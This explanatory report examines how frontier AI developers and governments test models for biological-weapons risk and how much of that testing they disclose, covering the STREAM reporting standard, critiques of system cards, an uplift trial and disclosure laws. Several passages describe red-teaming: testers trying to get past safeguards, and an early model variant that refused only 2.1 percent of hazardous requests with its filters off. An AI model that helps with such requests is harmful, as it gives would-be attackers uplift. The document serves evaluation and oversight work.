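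Public accounts of this work describe what the testers examine more clearly than how they handle the results. They don't make clear how long each body keeps biological transcripts, who else in government may read them, or whether a developer can object to a proposed publication. A developer should settle these points in writing before sending any material, particularly in the United States, where an agency may receive Freedom of Information Act requests for it.

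Government testing also depends on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute.

The American framework for early access, which President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, is voluntary too. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Pillsbury, another law firm, adds that the government's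 access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider misuse.

Thirty days would be about a week longer than the time between SecureBio's first access and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. But a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models qualify, so a model that was unusually capable in virology but ordinary at hacking might not. If a model did qualify, its review could still cover biology, because assessments may build on CAISI's existing work, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order gave agencies 60 days to act, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

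### What a security clearance changes

A security clearance does not entitle its holder to see a developer's file. The file is normally unclassified, so the developer can show it to an uncleared virologist or refuse to show it to a cleared official. Any contract or export rule that covers the file still applies, although holders of an American clearance are usually citizens, who do not need an export license to read it in the United States.

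A developer may accept a security clearance as evidence that a reviewer is trustworthy, which could shorten its own vetting. The larger benefit is that cleared reviewers can compare the developer's evidence with classified intelligence. They might know that a group is attempting something the developer considered far-fetched, or that an obstacle is easier to overcome than the public literature suggests.

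Their conclusions are harder to share. If they draw on classified intelligence, they may have to classify their analysis, even though the transcripts they started with were not secret. The developer's uncleared staff and most nonprofit or university reviewers could not read it. Something similar may happen under the June framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models, and that the classified record will make it hard for them to challenge a designation. An agency that found a biological weakness this way would have to write an unclassified version of its finding that told the developer enough to fix the weakness without revealing the intelligence behind it.

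## Reporting biological findings when details are withheld

Most readers of a system card will never see the questions, the transcripts or a reviewer's full report. They can still judge much of a result from facts that would not help an attacker, such as how many questions the test had, who marked the answers and what score would have changed the developer's conclusion.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard that lists 28 items a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. The group included staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns half a point for an item if it gives the minimum information required, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the rest.

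| Item | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | The ability tested, the type of attacker and the route to misuse | Why the test suits that threat, and its main limits |
| 2. Strength of evidence | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | The score ranges, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| 3. Example | One question and a sample answer | Whether the example is typical |
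| 4. Size | Number of questions used | Size of the full test, and how testers chose a subset |
| 5. Format | Type of answer required | Unusual scoring, and changes to the designer's method |
| 6. Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks, and treatment of ambiguous questions |
| 7. Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number and recruitment |
| 8. Human grading | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
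| 9. Human agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| 10. Automated grader | The model used | Any modifications |
| 11. Automated grading | Instructions, and how the grader judged answers | A sample prompt, and how testers combined repeated grades |
| 12. Check on the grader | Whether anyone compared it with people or another model | A measure of agreement |
| 13. Model version | Which versions testers used, and whether one matched the release | An estimate of any difference in ability |
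| 14. Safeguards | Which were on, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried |
| 15. Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | Prompting, tools and sampling | Detailed methods and resource limits |
| 16. Score | A suitable average or maximum | Clear figures, and why the developer chose that statistic |
| 17. Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
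| 18. Other conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there were none | Figures, or a reason for not testing |
| 19. Human comparison group | Number and qualifications | Recruitment |
| 20. Human scores | Summary figures | Uncertainty, and differences from the model's test |
| 21. Human conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and time actually spent |
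| 22. No human comparison | The reason | Supporting details |
| 23. Substitute comparison | Another reference point | Why it is valid, and its uncertainties |
| 24. Conclusion | The risk judgment and its effect on decisions | How much each piece of evidence counted |
| 25. Falsification | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer put this on record beforehand |
| 26. Forecast | Likely improvement over the next three to six months | Reasons, and when the next threshold might arrive |
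| 27. Time | How long the safety team had to consider results before release | A rough figure |
| 28. Disagreement | Whether any arose | A summary, and how the developer handled it |

A test marked by people needs items 7 to 9, one marked by software needs items 10 to 12, and a multiple-choice test needs neither set. The facts must appear in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that is only in the benchmark's original paper.

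Several items specifically allow authors to withhold sensitive material. Authors may redact most of the example question if readers can still see how complex the task is. They may also redact grading instructions and the sample prompt for an automated grader, and omit methods of defeating safeguards, sensitive elicitation details and sensitive parts of a disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that other items could also raise hazards, and leave those cases to authors' judgment.

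An author can withhold information without losing credit, but the report must confirm that the developer gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide a statement about it. For example, the independent party could confirm that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. Readers then have to trust that party, so the statement is more useful if it makes clear who reviewed the information, what they saw and what they concluded.

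STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the developer described it honestly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They also consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on even one applicable item. That seems too strict for the forecast, which isn't needed to check a present result, but it is reasonable for the answer key or the model version.

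### How published reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, applied the STREAM standard to three system cards from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the study shows what developers chose to disclose without it.

Two analysts independently graded most of the benchmarks, then met with a third to settle differences. Only one analyst did the first round for Gemini. The analysts sent their draft judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were good at applying it but not the best people to judge whether its requirements are the right ones.

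The study counted 23 criteria, apparently because it merged the alternatives. Across all cards and benchmarks, it found eight criteria fully met at least once, another eight met only partly, and seven not met at all. The cards met far fewer criteria for any single benchmark. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test but 8 of 22 for long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result for a single benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

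The omissions could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI's system card reported the same score, 59 percent, for o3 and the older o1 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, which requires the model to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the easier format may have hidden real progress. OpenAI disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result.

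Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The researchers added human expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But on VCT, their human score came from the harder format and the model's from the easier one, so the comparison favors the model. Items 5 and 20 are meant to catch this kind of mismatch.

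The seven unmet criteria included example questions, full elicitation details and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Security might explain why the first two were withheld, but it is a poor explanation for the third, because a developer can say, without revealing any questions, that it would raise the risk rating if its model beat experts on two tests. The researchers suggest that developers may omit this evidence because they weigh evidence as a whole and find it hard to state rules in advance. They recommend publishing indicative conditions that the developer can later revise.

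Three cards are a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other companies' reports were probably less detailed. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Epoch AI's criticism and the 2026 system cards

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, examined whether eight developers' tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence of this, mostly because they revealed so little. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, since nobody could rule the danger out.

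Part of their complaint was about secrecy. Anthropic had measured how much Claude improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and it defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold improvement. People using only the internet scored 25 percent, so the threshold was 125 percent. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100 percent, and the card did not give the range. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the marking guide, but publishing the highest possible score would not help anyone build a weapon.

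Ho and Berg also found that models were quickly reaching top scores on most public benchmarks. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high one is hard to interpret because real laboratory work is messier than these tests. They found VCT more informative than the other common benchmarks. They also noted that text-based tests miss hands-on skill and access to equipment, that developers have an incentive to test too little, and that outsiders could rarely compare different companies' models on the same private test. They found no published biological evaluations from four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

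OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card on November 17, 2026, the day it released the model. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for that rating from those for "Critical", the next level up, and from tests the company ran only for information. This answers part of item 24, because readers can see which tests OpenAI meant to count toward which judgment.

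*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages that give useful detail about several of the newer tests. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Readers can also tell from the number of results that the test is small. If OpenAI had simply marked each prediction right or wrong, a score of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

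In another test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. OpenAI disclosed that the task used three harmless stand-in organisms, represented several weeks of work and assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. It also said it had not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. The 2025 cards disclosed much less about similar tests. But Ho and Berg's objection about equipment still applies, because the simulation provides the equipment, and a score without a threshold cannot show whether the model is safe or dangerous.

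OpenAI withheld the most detail about an exercise on new biological threats. It invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those an attacker with no specialist knowledge might write. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", and said it withheld specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

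That is an attention hazard, and a list of the model's best ideas should not be in a system card. The verdict is still weak evidence, because only two people gave it and short prompts from an imagined novice do not show what an expert could get out of the model with persistent questioning. The ban on sharing also makes STREAM's usual remedy impossible, since no one but the testers can check their verdict against the transcripts. OpenAI could have disclosed how long the experts worked, how many ideas they rated and whether they agreed, without describing any of the ideas.

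Outside testing has answered some of the criticism about incentives. SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. It also published a result that was embarrassing for OpenAI. With its separate biological filters switched off, the early variant with the safeguard gap refused only 2.1 percent of requests on one hazardous task, while earlier models had refused all of them. Because OpenAI had already fixed the weakness, SecureBio could report its size without helping anyone exploit it.

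SecureBio tests other companies' models on the same questions, so readers can now make some of the comparisons that Ho and Berg wanted. High scores are no easier to interpret, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's large lead over human experts on VCT shows that it is very good at answering virology questions, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. To assess that doubt, readers would need to know not only the verdict but also how close the model came, which results would have reversed the verdict, and when Anthropic expects a later model to cross the threshold. STREAM covers these points under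 items 2, 25 and 26, none of which requires hazardous detail.

### What a laboratory trial can publish

Ho and Berg thought that only physical experiments could answer the skeptics. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They preregistered the design, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. Together, the tasks modeled a longer workflow relevant to biological misuse.

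AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, how many people completed the core set of tasks. Roughly four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it.

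So few people finished that the main result is compatible with very different effects. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. At the favorable end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. "No significant difference" therefore means that the trial did not detect a large effect, and AI may still have helped.

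The models are also out of date. OpenAI's best model in spring 2025 scored well below GPT-6.2 Astra on VCT, so we can't assume that a novice would get the same amount of help today. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials could mislead in either direction. Supplying the equipment removes an obstacle a real attacker would face, while a trial lasting weeks gives participants less time to learn than a determined attacker might have.

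Readers don't need a laboratory protocol to understand what the trial found and how uncertain the result is. The group sizes, random assignment, outcome chosen in advance and success rates are enough, and an attacker learns very little from them. Results for each intermediate step would need more care, because they could show where novices get stuck and where AI helps them continue.

STREAM does not yet set full requirements for uplift studies, but McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them. Many considered paper-only exercises a highly dubious substitute for real threats. Interviewees also said that safe stand-ins may not behave like the dangerous agents they replace, and that a study cannot easily both follow a whole process and examine single steps closely. STREAM provisionally advises researchers to explain how they chose the task and its measurements, and to disclose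 as much of the design as they safely can.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, most of the detail goes to a regulator. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how, and the European Commission also uses it when judging companies that have not signed. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the market. They may not redact the report unless national security law requires it, and they must include a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore read material that STREAM lets developers remove from a public model card.

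The public gets much less under the Code. Signatories publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They don't have to explain each omission to the public, but they must keep their documentation for at least ten years.

GovAI argued in October 2026 that even the regulator may struggle to use what it receives. It found that evaluations differ in method and format, and that they cover the ordinary public version of a model more consistently than programs that give trusted users wider access. This matters in biology because, as SecureBio points out, a developer may switch off its filters for trusted users, and results with the filters on would not apply to those users. GovAI also found little information about how companies respond to worrying findings. It recommends,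 among other things, a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each danger threshold.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These risks include expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

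OpenAI showed how this can work in its account of its threat exercise, where it told readers what kind of finding was missing and why. But a developer could satisfy SB 53's wording with a single phrase such as "removed for public safety", and the law does not require an outsider to check whether that is true. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a case arises, the attorney general can compare the retained copy with the public version.

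New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their published safety protocols without giving a reason for each one. It required them to keep the full protocol until five years after the model went out of use, and state officials could ask to see it with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including its duty to justify redactions. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Summaries written before the amendments still circulate, so developers should work from the final text.

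### Justified and convenient withholding

A developer that reveals too much cannot take it back, but hiding weak evidence also does damage, which is harder to see. The public may trust a model that nobody tested properly, or a government may restrict one because of an alarming result that would not have survived scrutiny. Withholding a passage is right if it would help an attacker. Most of the facts STREAM covers would not, so a developer seldom has to choose between revealing too much and hiding weak evidence.

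Suppose one developer writes that its model scored below the danger threshold on a private virology test, and that it has withheld the details for safety. Another reports that its model scored 41 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points, on a 300-question test. The threshold was 60 percent, a figure the developer gave to a government institute two months before testing. The developer also publishes one redacted question, and the institute confirms that its virologists read the full set and found it suitably hard. The second report gives readers nearly everything they need to decide whether to believe it, with almost no additional help to an attacker.

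The first developer may have done equally good work, but hazard cannot fully explain why a report omits the number of questions or the graders' qualifications along with the questions themselves. If a competitor has published the same kind of fact about a similar test without obvious harm, a company that calls it dangerous should be able to explain how its own case differs.

Readers should be more skeptical if the withheld evidence supports a conclusion that suits the developer, and if the developer set its criteria only after seeing the result. A reassuring verdict with no score, threshold or outside confirmation deserves little weight, even if the developer is right to withhold the details. The developer then has to base its safety claim on something else that people can check.
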